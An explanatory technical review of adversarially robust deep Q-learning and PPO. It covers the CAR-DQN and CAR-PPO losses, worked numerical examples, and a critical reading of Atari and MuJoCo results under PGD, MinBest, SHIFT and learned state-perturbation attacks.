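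A recent experiment supports the distinction. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents on a grid with a table of Q-values, on a continuous version of the grid, and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. A method that collected experience under attack, but learned with the ordinary Bellman target and then acted greedily, did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning. Most of the protection came from changing how the agent chose its actions. The agent tracked which true states were possible and took the action with the best worst-case value across those states.

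Venkatesh and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a greedy policy even if its Q-values are accurate, by showing it an observation whose best action is poor in the true state. Reducing the Q-value error, in any norm, cannot prevent this. But the attack can only work where the consistency assumption fails, as it often does on a grid, where neighbouring squares may have different best moves.

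## How does CAR-DQN train for both goals with one loss?

The weighted Bellman error ignores altered frames, because the agent never visits them. CAR-DQN (Consistent Adversarial Robust Deep Q-Network) is the training method that Li and colleagues designed to include them. They start from the largest Bellman error over all states and actions, weighting each error by d(s, a), the density with which the agent visits s and takes a:

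$$\mathcal{L}_\infty(\theta)=\sup_{s,a}\; d(s,a)\,\big|\mathcal{T}Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a)\big|$$

"Sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if none is largest. 𝒯 is still the ordinary Bellman operator, not the CAR operator.

### Where the altered frames come in

Li and colleagues then rewrite the objective with a second maximum, over the permitted observations ŝ of each state:

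$$\mathcal{L}_{car}(\theta)=\sup_{s,a}\; d(s,a)\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big|\mathcal{T}Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a)\big|$$

The paper's appendix presents the two expressions as equal. They would be equal without the weights, because every altered observation is itself a state, so the first maximum already covers it. With the weights they can differ, because the second expression uses the error at ŝ but the weight at s.

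Suppose there is one action and two states, x and y, and the attacker can show either as the other. The agent visits x with weight 0.9 and y with weight 0.1, and the Bellman errors are 0.1 at x and 2 at y. The first expression gives the larger of 0.09 and 0.2, which is 0.2. The second gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The second is never smaller than the first, because ŝ = s is always permitted, so it is an upper bound. In 2025, Li and colleagues repeated the equality for CAR-DQN but wrote an inequality at the matching step for CAR-PPO, their policy-gradient method.

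The mistake does not harm the method. If training brings the upper bound close to zero, the original objective is close to zero too. The second expression is also more useful against an attacker, because it weights an altered frame by how often the agent visits the real frame behind it. This is the step that brings altered frames into the loss.

### A target from the true state

Computing 𝒯Q(ŝ, a) requires the reward and the next state that would follow from ŝ. The game never supplies them, because it always continues from the true state s. Li and colleagues therefore use the target for s in place of the target for ŝ:

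$$\mathcal{L}^{train}_{car}(\theta)=\sup_{s,a}\; d(s,a)\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big|\mathcal{T}Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a)\big|$$

Suppose the agent moves up in Pong, gets no reward, and reaches a frame whose best action has value 4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 3.96. If the network gives "up" a value of 3.90 on the real frame and 2.50 on the most damaging altered version, the errors are 0.06 and 1.46. An ordinary DQN trains on the 0.06 error, while CAR-DQN trains on the 1.46 error.

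This works only if the clean frame is available during training. Venkatesh and colleagues also compute their targets from the true state. They call this a modelling choice about what the training update may use, since a deployed agent has only the observation. The clean frame is easy to get in a simulator, but a robot learning from sensors that someone is already tampering with could not use this loss unmodified.

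The substitution introduces an error of its own. Let ℒ_diff be the same expression with |𝒯Q(ŝ, a) − 𝒯Q(s, a)| as the error. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathcal{L}^{train}_{car}-\mathcal{L}_{diff}\big|\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{car}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}^{train}_{car}+\mathcal{L}_{diff}$$

and in a smooth environment

$$\mathcal{L}_{diff}\;\le\;M\,(L_r+\gamma\,C\,L_P)\,\epsilon$$

where M is the highest visit density, L_r and L_P are the smoothness constants from the convergence result, and C is the larger of the bound on the network's Q-values and max|r|/(1 − γ).

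With the numbers from the convergence example and Q-values of at most 100, the bracketed term is again 100, so at a radius of 1/255 the substitute target is off by at most 0.39 before weighting. The distance from Q\* can be 100 times the Bellman error, which would be 39 here. With deterministic transitions, there may again be no finite L_P.

Only the upper bound in the two-sided inequality holds for the original objective, and it is the one the method needs. The lower bound fails if x and y in the earlier example have the same target, because ℒ_diff is then 0 and the training loss is 1.8, while the original objective is still 0.2.

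Li and colleagues point out that, because of the lower bound, reducing the training loss below ℒ_diff raises the minimum possible ℒ_car. Suppose ℒ_diff stays at 0.4. When the training loss is also 0.4, ℒ_car could be as low as 0, but if further training reduces the loss to 0.1, ℒ_car must be at least 0.3. The network is then matching the borrowed targets more closely than the altered observations' own targets justify. They suggest this as a possible source of instability in robust training.

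### From the worst state to a weighted batch

Nobody can search all states for the largest error, so CAR-DQN works on batches from the replay memory. For sample i, the worst error within the radius is

$$f_i=\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}\big|y_i-Q_\theta(\hat s,a_i)\big|,\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(s'_i,a')$$

Here θ̄ stands for the weights of a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that changes only occasionally so that the targets do not move at every step. The formula omits the visit weights because frequently visited states already appear in more batches.

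Training on the largest f_i alone would discard every other sample in the batch. Li and colleagues instead look for the sample weights that make the weighted sum of errors as large as possible, minus λ times a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for departing from equal weights. The solution is a softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}^{soft}_{car}=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\lambda}}$$

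A batch of three samples with worst errors 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 shows the effect of λ:

| | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 1.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (λ → ∞) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| λ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| Maximum (λ → 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |

In a larger batch, the same λ gives a loss much closer to a plain average. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 and batches of 32 in the version with interval bounds. If 31 samples have a worst error of 0.2 and one has 1.5, that last sample gets 10.6 percent of the weight, compared with 3.1 percent in a plain average. The loss is 0.34, compared with an average of 0.24 and a maximum of 1.5. CAR-DQN's loss is therefore a fairly loose approximation to the infinity norm unless the errors are large compared with λ.

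More even weights may be better when outcomes are random. The Bellman operator averages over possible next states, but each y_i comes from a single transition. Suppose an action ends the game and gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its correct value is 0.1. In a batch that contains both outcomes, an estimate of 0.5 minimizes the largest error, while minimizing the average squared error would lead to 0.1. In practice, Li and colleagues replace the absolute value with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so more even weights bring the estimate closer to the correct value. The problem is minor in Atari games, which are largely deterministic.

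### The training loop

Li and colleagues start from an ordinary DQN that Zhang and colleagues had already trained for 6 million steps, and train it for another 4.5 million. The radius rises smoothly from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million steps and then stays there. At a radius of zero the only permitted observation is the real frame, so training begins with the ordinary Bellman error under soft weights. Each step then runs as follows:

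1. The agent receives the unaltered frame and takes the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one (1 percent of the time by the end of the schedule).
2. Like any DQN, it stores the step in the replay memory and draws a random batch.
3. It computes each target from the real next frame. The current network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value, a variant known as Double DQN that reduces overestimation. (The published pseudocode picks this action from the current frame, presumably a misprint.)
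4. It estimates each worst error f_i within the current radius.
5. It computes the weights α_i and adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Every 2,000 steps, in the interval-bound version, it copies the current network into the target network.

No attacker interferes while the agent plays. The alterations occur only in step 4, where there are two options.

With PGD, the agent searches for the altered frame whose Q-value for the action is furthest from the target y. With interval bounds, it computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on that Q-value over the whole neighbourhood, and takes the larger of |y − l| and |y − u|. Suppose the target is 5 and the Q-value really ranges from 4.4 to 5.3, so the true worst error is 0.6. PGD might find a frame with a value of 4.6, giving an error of 0.4, while interval bounds of 4.1 and 5.8 would give 0.9. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst error and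 interval bounds give an upper bound, so a small loss guarantees a small worst error only with interval bounds. However, part of the loss that the network learns to reduce may come from slack in the bounds.

Li and colleagues report these training times for 4.5 million frames on identical hardware:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 12 |
| CAR-DQN | 14 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20 |
| SA-DQN | 27 |

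These times reflect differences in bounds and batch size as well as in the loss function. SA-DQN used tighter bounds than the others, and RADIAL-DQN used batches of 128, while the rest used 16 or 32. CAR-DQN needs no more memory than ordinary training. Once trained, it is as fast as a plain DQN because it chooses each action with one pass through the network.

### Keeping the value or keeping the action

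An agent resists an attack on a frame if its best action stays the same on every permitted version of that frame. This property can be called action consistency, and Zhang and colleagues designed SA-DQN's penalty to encourage it. CAR-DQN instead trains for value consistency, which means that an action's Q-value stays near one target across all permitted versions of the frame.

If every value matches its target exactly, the best action cannot change, but the values can change a lot without changing the best action. Suppose the network gives "up" 10 and "down" 4 on the real frame, and 7 and 3 on an altered one. The agent goes up either way, and SA-DQN's penalty is at its minimum because "up" leads by more than 1. If the target for "up" is 10, CAR-DQN still counts an error of 3. However, CAR-DQN penalizes near-ties less than SA-DQN does. If the values are 5.0 and 4.9 on the real frame and swap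 on the altered one, the agent's choice changes, but an error of 0.1 hardly affects CAR-DQN's loss.

A little algebra shows how the single loss combines the two goals. If the Q-value ranges from l to u over the neighbourhood, with midpoint m = (l + u)/2, then

$$\max\big(|y-l|,\,|y-u|\big)=|y-m|+\frac{u-l}{2}$$

The first term measures accuracy and the second measures how much the value varies within the radius. In the example with a target of 5 and bounds of 4.1 and 5.8, they are 0.05 and 0.85. CAR-DQN therefore contains a robustness penalty, with its weight fixed at 1 instead of set by a parameter such as κ. If a change to the network narrows the range by 0.6, the second term falls by 0.3, so the loss falls by 0.1 even if the midpoint moves 0.2 further from the target. The penalty applies whenever the range has any width, whereas SA-DQN's becomes constant once the best action has a safe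 lead.

This can reduce reward even where the consistency assumption holds. For example, an agent at a fork can go left to a gold room for no reward, or right to a silver room for a reward of 1. In either room, "open" and "leave" both end the game. "Open" gives a reward of 10 in the gold room and 4 in the silver room, and "leave" gives none. The attacker can make either room look like the other but cannot disguise the fork. "Open" is best in both rooms, so the assumption holds and the attack is harmless. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

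Under CAR-DQN's loss, if the network gives "open" its correct values of 10 and 4, the worst error is 6 in each room, because each room's neighbourhood contains the other. If it gives "open" a value of 7 in both rooms, the worst error falls to 3. But then left looks worth 6.3 and right looks worth 7.3, so the agent goes right and earns 4.6. Any other common value leads to the same choice, since right is always ahead by 1. An action-consistent network could keep the correct values and earn 9 with or without the attack.

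The damage depends on two real states with very different values being within the attack radius of each other, which smoothness would rule out. Such pairs are probably rare on Atari at a radius of 1/255, given how much real frames differ when something moves. If no altered image can come from two different frames, a flexible enough network can give each frame's neighbourhood its own value. This may still be hard to learn, because the network has to respond to a moving ball that might change 20 pixels by 25 grey levels each, a total of 500, while ignoring an attacker who can shift all 7,056 pixels by one level.

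In return, CAR-DQN avoids a problem with a separate penalty, which can keep the network choosing the wrong action. In the earlier example, SA-DQN with κ = 1.5 kept choosing "up" indefinitely although "down" was better. CAR-DQN's loss does not depend on which action the network currently prefers. At a small enough radius, it moves both actions' estimates toward their targets, and "down" overtakes "up". The two terms can still pull in different directions. Li and colleagues saw occasional instability in CAR-DQN's training too, and conjecture that the combined loss gives a bad update direction on some unusual batches.

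The loss also leaves out the actions that the agent did not take, since each sample trains the value of only one action. No attack within the radius can change the agent's choice on a frame if every action's worst error is at most δ and the best action's target is more than 2δ above the others. But in a game with six actions and 1 percent random exploration, the agent tries each action it does not prefer about once in 600 steps, so an altered frame could inflate the value of one of these actions with little effect on the loss. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN compare the alternatives directly on every sample, while CAR-DQN relies on rare exploratory moves, and on the layers that all the actions share, to limit the errors in the other values.

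## Do the experiments show both returns rising together?

Li and colleagues tested CAR-DQN on the Atari games Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They started from an ordinary DQN that played all four well without an attack but scored at or near the minimum under a PGD attack. After CAR-DQN training, the return under PGD was about as high as the clean return in every game. The clean return rose by 19 percent in RoadRunner and 2 percent in BankHeist, stayed at the maximum in Pong, and fell by 2 percent in Freeway. So both returns clearly rose in RoadRunner, and in the other games the return under attack rose with little or no loss of clean return.

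### Results at the training radius

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN from the same starting network for the same 4.5 million steps. They attacked every agent at a radius of 1/255, as in training. They used ten-step PGD and MinBest, an older attack that also tries to make the agent's preferred action look worse. These are average scores over 50 episodes, without an attack and then under PGD, for robust agents trained with guaranteed output bounds:

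| Method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

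The four robust methods tie in Pong, and RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN perform almost equally in Freeway and BankHeist. CAR-DQN leads mainly in RoadRunner, the hardest of the four games.

CAR-DQN's lead over RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner is uncertain under attack. MinBest lowered CAR-DQN's score more than PGD did, to 47,526, while RADIAL-DQN scored 46,082 under MinBest. The difference of 1,444 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1,600, because scores vary widely between episodes. Without an attack, CAR-DQN leads by 3,174 points, which is about twice its standard error.

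These standard errors describe how much one trained agent's scores vary, so they also leave out variation between training runs. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues report another CAR-DQN agent for RoadRunner, apparently trained with the same settings. Its clean score was nearly the same, at 49,500, but its action certification rate was 0.947 instead of 0.760. The training curves are better evidence on this point because they cover five random seeds. CAR-DQN's clean and PGD curves stay close together in all four games.

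CAR-DQN had the lowest certification rate of the four robust agents in Freeway (0.981), BankHeist (0.974) and RoadRunner (0.760, compared with 0.994 for RADIAL-DQN). In RoadRunner, about 24 percent of CAR-DQN's frames therefore have no guarantee that the action will stay the same under every attack within the radius, compared with 0.6 percent of RADIAL-DQN's. Many of those frames may still be safe, because the bounds are loose. But RADIAL-DQN's score under attack is backed by a nearly complete guarantee, while CAR-DQN's depends more on two particular attacks having failed.

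The choice of loss makes a much bigger difference when agents train with PGD instead of guaranteed bounds. These are the scores without an attack, under PGD and under MinBest:

| Game | SA-DQN, trained with PGD | CAR-DQN, trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 / 23.4 / 21.1 | 34.0 / 33.7 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,249 / 966 / 1,118 | 1,307 / 1,243 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 33,380 / 20,482 / 24,632 | 49,700 / 43,286 / 48,908 |

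Both methods used the same hyperparameters here, so this is the cleanest comparison of the two losses, and CAR-DQN did much better. But in RoadRunner its return was 13 percent lower under PGD than without an attack, and its certification rate was 0 in every game.

None of these scores shows that an agent reached the Bellman-optimal policy, except perhaps in Pong, where 21 is the maximum. During training, Li and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. RoadRunner awards points in hundreds, so every gain counted as 1. The agents were therefore maximising clipped rewards rather than the score in the table, and a higher score need not mean a policy closer to the one that Q\* gives.

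### Larger radii

In RoadRunner, Li and colleagues also trained agents at 3/255 and 5/255, and attacked each agent at all three radii. The scores under PGD were as follows:

| Method and training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN, 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL-DQN, 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
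| CAR-DQN, 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| RADIAL-DQN, 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| CAR-DQN, 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

When the attack radius is three times the training radius of 1/255, CAR-DQN loses 42 percent of its clean return and RADIAL-DQN only 9 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to RADIAL-DQN's margin and loose bounds, which they say act as a stronger constraint that helps at larger radii but lowers clean reward. They say their own loss is meant to protect the agent only at its training radius, and they leave protection beyond it to later work. For stronger attacks, they suggest training at a larger radius, and they note that CAR-DQN beats RADIAL-DQN whenever both train at the attack radius.

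Comparing the methods at equal training radii overstates CAR-DQN's advantage, because someone who expects a 3/255 attack doesn't have to train RADIAL-DQN at 3/255. The RADIAL-DQN agent trained at 1/255 scores 42,162 under PGD at 3/255 and 42,036 under MinBest. The CAR-DQN agent trained at 3/255 scores about the same, with 43,578 and 42,602, and the two agents' clean returns differ by only about 1,100. CAR-DQN does have an advantage against 5/255 attacks, where its agent trained at that radius beats every RADIAL-DQN agent under both PGD and MinBest.

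CAR-DQN's weakness beyond its training radius is also specific to RoadRunner. In Pong, CAR-DQN trained at 1/255 kept the full score of 21.0 under both attacks at 5/255, while MinBest reduced RADIAL-DQN to 4.9. In BankHeist, CAR-DQN scored 1,191 and RADIAL-DQN scored 733 under the worse of the two attacks at 5/255. In Freeway, the two methods scored about the same.

A trade-off reappears within CAR-DQN. As the training radius grows from 1/255 to 3/255 and then 5/255, its clean return in RoadRunner falls from 49,398 to 47,348 and then 42,545. Episode-to-episode variation could explain the first drop, but the total fall of 6,853 points is about three standard errors. The 42,545 figure seems to come from fewer episodes than the others. RoadRunner scores are multiples of 100, so an average over 50 episodes must be even, and 42,545 is odd.

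The experiment can't show whether this decline comes from how the agents were trained or from the game itself forcing a choice between the two returns. A larger radius loosens the interval bounds, and CAR-DQN's loss penalises any spread in the Q-values, including spread that comes only from loose bounds. The agents also had the same 4.5 million steps to learn a harder task. But the consistency assumption becomes more demanding as the radius grows. At 5/255, an attacker can make two frames look identical if they differ by no more than ten grey levels in any pixel, compared with two levels at 1/255.

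### What the ablations isolate

An ablation changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Li and colleagues trained agents on the 1-norm and 2-norm of the Bellman error, using only real frames. They also varied λ, the setting that controls how strongly CAR-DQN favours the samples with the largest errors. The scores without an attack and under PGD at 1/255 were:

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
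|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm, real frames | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| 2-norm, real frames | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
| CAR-DQN, equal weights (λ = ∞) | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| CAR-DQN, λ = 1 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| CAR-DQN, worst sample only (λ = 0) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

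Li and colleagues take the collapse of the 1-norm and 2-norm agents as confirmation that robustness requires the infinity norm. But the 2-norm agent did not collapse in Freeway, where its score was poor but practically the same with and without an attack. Perhaps it mostly walked forward regardless of the cars, which would leave an attacker little to exploit.

A bigger problem is that only the CAR-DQN agents trained on altered frames, so the norm may not be what made them robust. The agent with equal weights helps separate the two effects, because it averages over the batch as an ordinary DQN does but still uses the worst altered version of each frame. It scored 36,760 under PGD in RoadRunner, compared with 0 for the 1-norm agent. Favouring large errors, with λ = 1, added another 11,470. In the other three games, training on altered frames with equal weights produced at least 93 percent of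 the improvement under PGD. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the altered frames.

This partly agrees with the theory. Taking the worst altered version of a frame is itself a maximum over that frame's neighbourhood, so it can catch a narrow error that an average would miss. The results give less support to concentrating training on the largest error across all states. The λ = 0 agent comes closest to doing that, and it did far worse than the other two CAR-DQN agents in RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent using only one sample from each batch.

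Even the extra 11,470 points may be partly due to luck in training. Li and colleagues found similar performance in RoadRunner for λ anywhere from 0.5 to 10. But λ = 10 is almost the same as equal weights (λ = ∞). In a batch with 31 errors of 0.2 and one of 1.5, it gives the largest error 3.5 percent of the weight, compared with 3.1 percent in a plain average. Unless the errors in RoadRunner are much larger than these, it is hard to see why λ = 10 should do well and λ = ∞ badly.

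The 1-norm agent also helps estimate how much of CAR-DQN's higher clean return comes from extra training. CAR-DQN trained for 4.5 million more steps than the starting DQN. If the 1-norm agent started from the same network, its RoadRunner score of 43,795 is roughly what ordinary training would have achieved with those extra steps. Extra training may therefore account for about 2,300 of CAR-DQN's 7,900-point gain over the starting DQN. It doesn't affect the comparison with the other robust methods, because they had the same extra steps.

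### Changes that keep the best move the same

A small radius rules out many changes that a person would barely notice. If the whole picture shifts one pixel to the side, the pixels at the edges of objects change a lot, but the best action stays the same. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six such changes: brightness and contrast, blurring, rotation, shifting, perspective change, and compression artefacts. The attacker needs no access to the network, since the same change works against different agents.

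Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the game's minimum score). SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN were robust to small changes in each pixel, but shifting the image by one or two pixels or rotating it by 1.4 to 3 degrees caused damage of at least 0.99 to both agents in BankHeist and Pong.

Korkmaz also concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does, but the evidence is mixed. At those same settings, the ordinary agents collapsed too. In BankHeist, blurring ruined the ordinary agent, with a damage of 0.983, but hardly affected SA-DQN, at 0.003. The best support comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made robustly trained agents collapse almost completely and had a negligible effect on ordinary ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that certified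 robust training limits how well agents generalise.

If those brightness values are grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the mildest change makes every pixel 3.1 levels brighter. The attacks discussed so far could make that change at a radius of 3.1/255, only about three times the radius in the main CAR-DQN tests. CAR-DQN did not exist when Korkmaz ran these experiments, but uniform brightening would be an easy extra test for it.

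Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the tests in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* and got similarly mixed results. In Pong, a one-degree rotation reduced SA-DQN's return to −18 and an ordinary DQN's to −20. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better than the ordinary DQN under blurring (27 against 18) but worse under rotation (21 against 26.6). They did not include CAR-DQN in this part of their work.

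These failures don't show that clean and attacked return conflict. The ball and paddles in a slightly rotated Pong frame keep their relative positions, so one policy could in principle play well with and without the rotation. But CAR-DQN trains only on altered frames within its radius, so there is little reason to expect it to handle rotations.

### Changes that call for a different move

Sun and colleagues tested CAR-DQN against their own attack, SHIFT. It generates a realistic game frame from the preceding ones using a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise step by step. At each step, the attacker shifts the image slightly toward one that will make the agent choose a bad action for the true state. The resulting frame can show the ball in a different place or leave out a pedestrian who is on the road.

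These are average scores over 10 runs when SHIFT replaced every frame while staying consistent with the real history of the game:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 680 | 13,500 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.4 | 3 | 480 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 20.2 | 6 | 120 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | 12 | 1,100 |

CAR-DQN did little better when the attacker intervened on at most a quarter of the frames, picking those where the choice of action mattered most. It scored −20.0 in Pong, 24 in BankHeist and 920 in RoadRunner, although its Freeway score recovered to 20.8.

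CAR-DQN did worse than SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in Freeway in both versions of this test, possibly because it responds more to the cars. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it earned about three points more than SA-DQN without an attack, and an agent that relies more on its observations can lose more when they are false. Other comparisons with the earlier results are difficult because the ordinary DQN used by Sun and colleagues scored 13,500 in RoadRunner without an attack, about a third of the 41,492 in the 2024 tests, and they list no clean scores for their CAR-DQN agents alongside these results.

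The collapse doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ISA-MDP excludes this attack. When the attacker moves the ball, the best action for the false frame can be wrong for the true state, which violates the consistency assumption. An agent that judges each frame on its own then faces the same problem as the agent in the game with states L and R, because the attacker hides the information that determines the right action.

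The same paper gives some independent support to the assumption for small pixel changes. Sun and colleagues, who were trying to break existing defences, argue that these defences look effective because attacks limited to a radius can barely alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, PGD at 15/255 made the picture visibly noisy but left the pedestrians where they were. Li and colleagues make a similar claim about Atari.

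### Stronger attacks within the radius

The Atari tests are also incomplete inside the radius, because PGD and MinBest can miss damaging changes. Against RADIAL-DQN in Pong at 5/255, PGD left the score at 21.0, while MinBest reduced it to 4.9. Against the version of CAR-DQN trained with PGD, PGD did more damage, with a score of −21.0 compared with −0.8 under MinBest. The lower of the two scores is therefore the better estimate of an agent's worst case.

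Both attacks also work one frame at a time. A learned attacker can plan ahead because it is a reinforcement learning agent trained to reduce the victim's reward. The 2024 tests of CAR-DQN on Atari did not include a learned attacker.

No one appears to have measured CAR-DQN's return against a learned attacker at 1/255 yet. In recent work, Venkatesh and colleagues froze each of their trained agents and then trained a DQN to attack it, but they used grids and a pole-balancing task and did not test CAR-DQN or any Atari game. RoadRunner would be the most informative game for this test of CAR-DQN, since about a quarter of its frames have no guarantee in the main CAR-DQN result.

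## Why does the trade-off return in policy-gradient training?

CAR-DQN lost little or no clean return on the Atari games, where the agent chooses among a few buttons. But a simulated robot can apply any force within a range at each joint, so the agent can't list a Q-value for every action. Researchers usually train such agents with a policy-gradient method, in which a network outputs action probabilities directly. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

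The usual choice is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The agent plays for a while, and PPO then estimates the advantage A of each action it took, meaning how much better the action did than the agent's average from that state. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$g(\rho,A)=\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\}$$

The clip function keeps ρ within η of 1. If A is 2 and η is 0.2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises g from 2 to 2.4, and raising ρ further leaves g at 2.4. This stops one batch of experience from changing the policy too much.

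The Bellman optimality equation has only one solution, and Q-learning works toward it. PPO follows the slope of the return at the current policy, so it can stop wherever the slope is zero, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere.

### Training against learned attackers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* used a learned attacker, called SA-RL when it is used to test a finished agent. The training method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the attacker against a frozen agent, then trains the agent against a frozen attacker, and repeats.

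PA-ATLA alternates in the same way but uses a different attacker, PA-AD. This attacker chooses only the direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and a gradient step then finds a change to the observation that has this effect. This makes the attacker's problem smaller. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, for example, an action has 17 numbers, compared with 348 for an observation.

Li and colleagues object that alternating training has no theoretical guarantee. They use SA-RL and PA-AD to test their own agents, but they don't compare those agents with ATLA or PA-ATLA.

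### CAR-PPO

In the 2025 paper that introduced the ISA-MDP, Li and colleagues carry their argument about norms over to action probabilities. They describe PPO as moving the current policy toward an improved policy φ, which gives more probability to actions with a higher advantage:

$$\varphi(a|s)\;\propto\;e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

If two actions have advantages of 1 and 0 and β is 2, φ assigns them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. PPO reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the agent visits. KL divergence measures how much the policies' probabilities differ.

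As with Q-functions, a policy's average divergence from φ can be small even when its divergence in some states is large. Li and colleagues prove that in some games a policy can be very close to φ on average and act well in nearly every state, yet almost every state has another within the attacker's reach where the policy chooses a wrong action. If the largest divergence over all states is small, only a narrow band of states remains exposed.

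The proof assumes that φ ranks the best action first in every state. That may be true late in successful training, but φ depends on the current policy's advantages, so a poor policy can produce a poor φ. The theory also assumes a finite number of actions, while the robots have a continuous range. If the best force at a joint varies smoothly with the joint's angle, almost any misreading of the angle changes the best force slightly. The intrinsic neighbourhood then shrinks to little more than the true state, and the ISA-MDP theorem applies to almost no real attacks, even though a slightly wrong force may barely reduce the reward.

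CAR-PPO trains on the worst altered observation for each sample:

$$f_i=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_i)\big)-\min_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}g\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|\hat s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i|s_i)},\,A_i\right)$$

The first term rewards the policy's entropy, ℋ, to keep the policy somewhat random. Suppose an action had probability 0.5 and an advantage of 2. If the network gives it probability 0.55 on the true observation and 0.3 on the most damaging altered one, g is 2.2 on the true observation and 1.2 on the altered one. CAR-PPO trains on the 1.2, which raises the action's probability on the altered observation. It weights the samples with the same softmax as CAR-DQN, so larger losses count for more, and adds the result to the ordinary PPO loss with weight κ.

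Li and colleagues tested it on four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They used six attacks, from random noise to SA-RL and PA-AD. The perturbation radius was 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for the other two. SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO are the PPO versions of the methods tested on Atari. The table shows each agent's clean return, followed by its lowest average return under any of the six attacks:

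| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO (PGD) | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO matched ordinary PPO's return without an attack and lost only 4 percent of its return under the worst attack, but on Hopper the worst attack still reduced its return by more than half.

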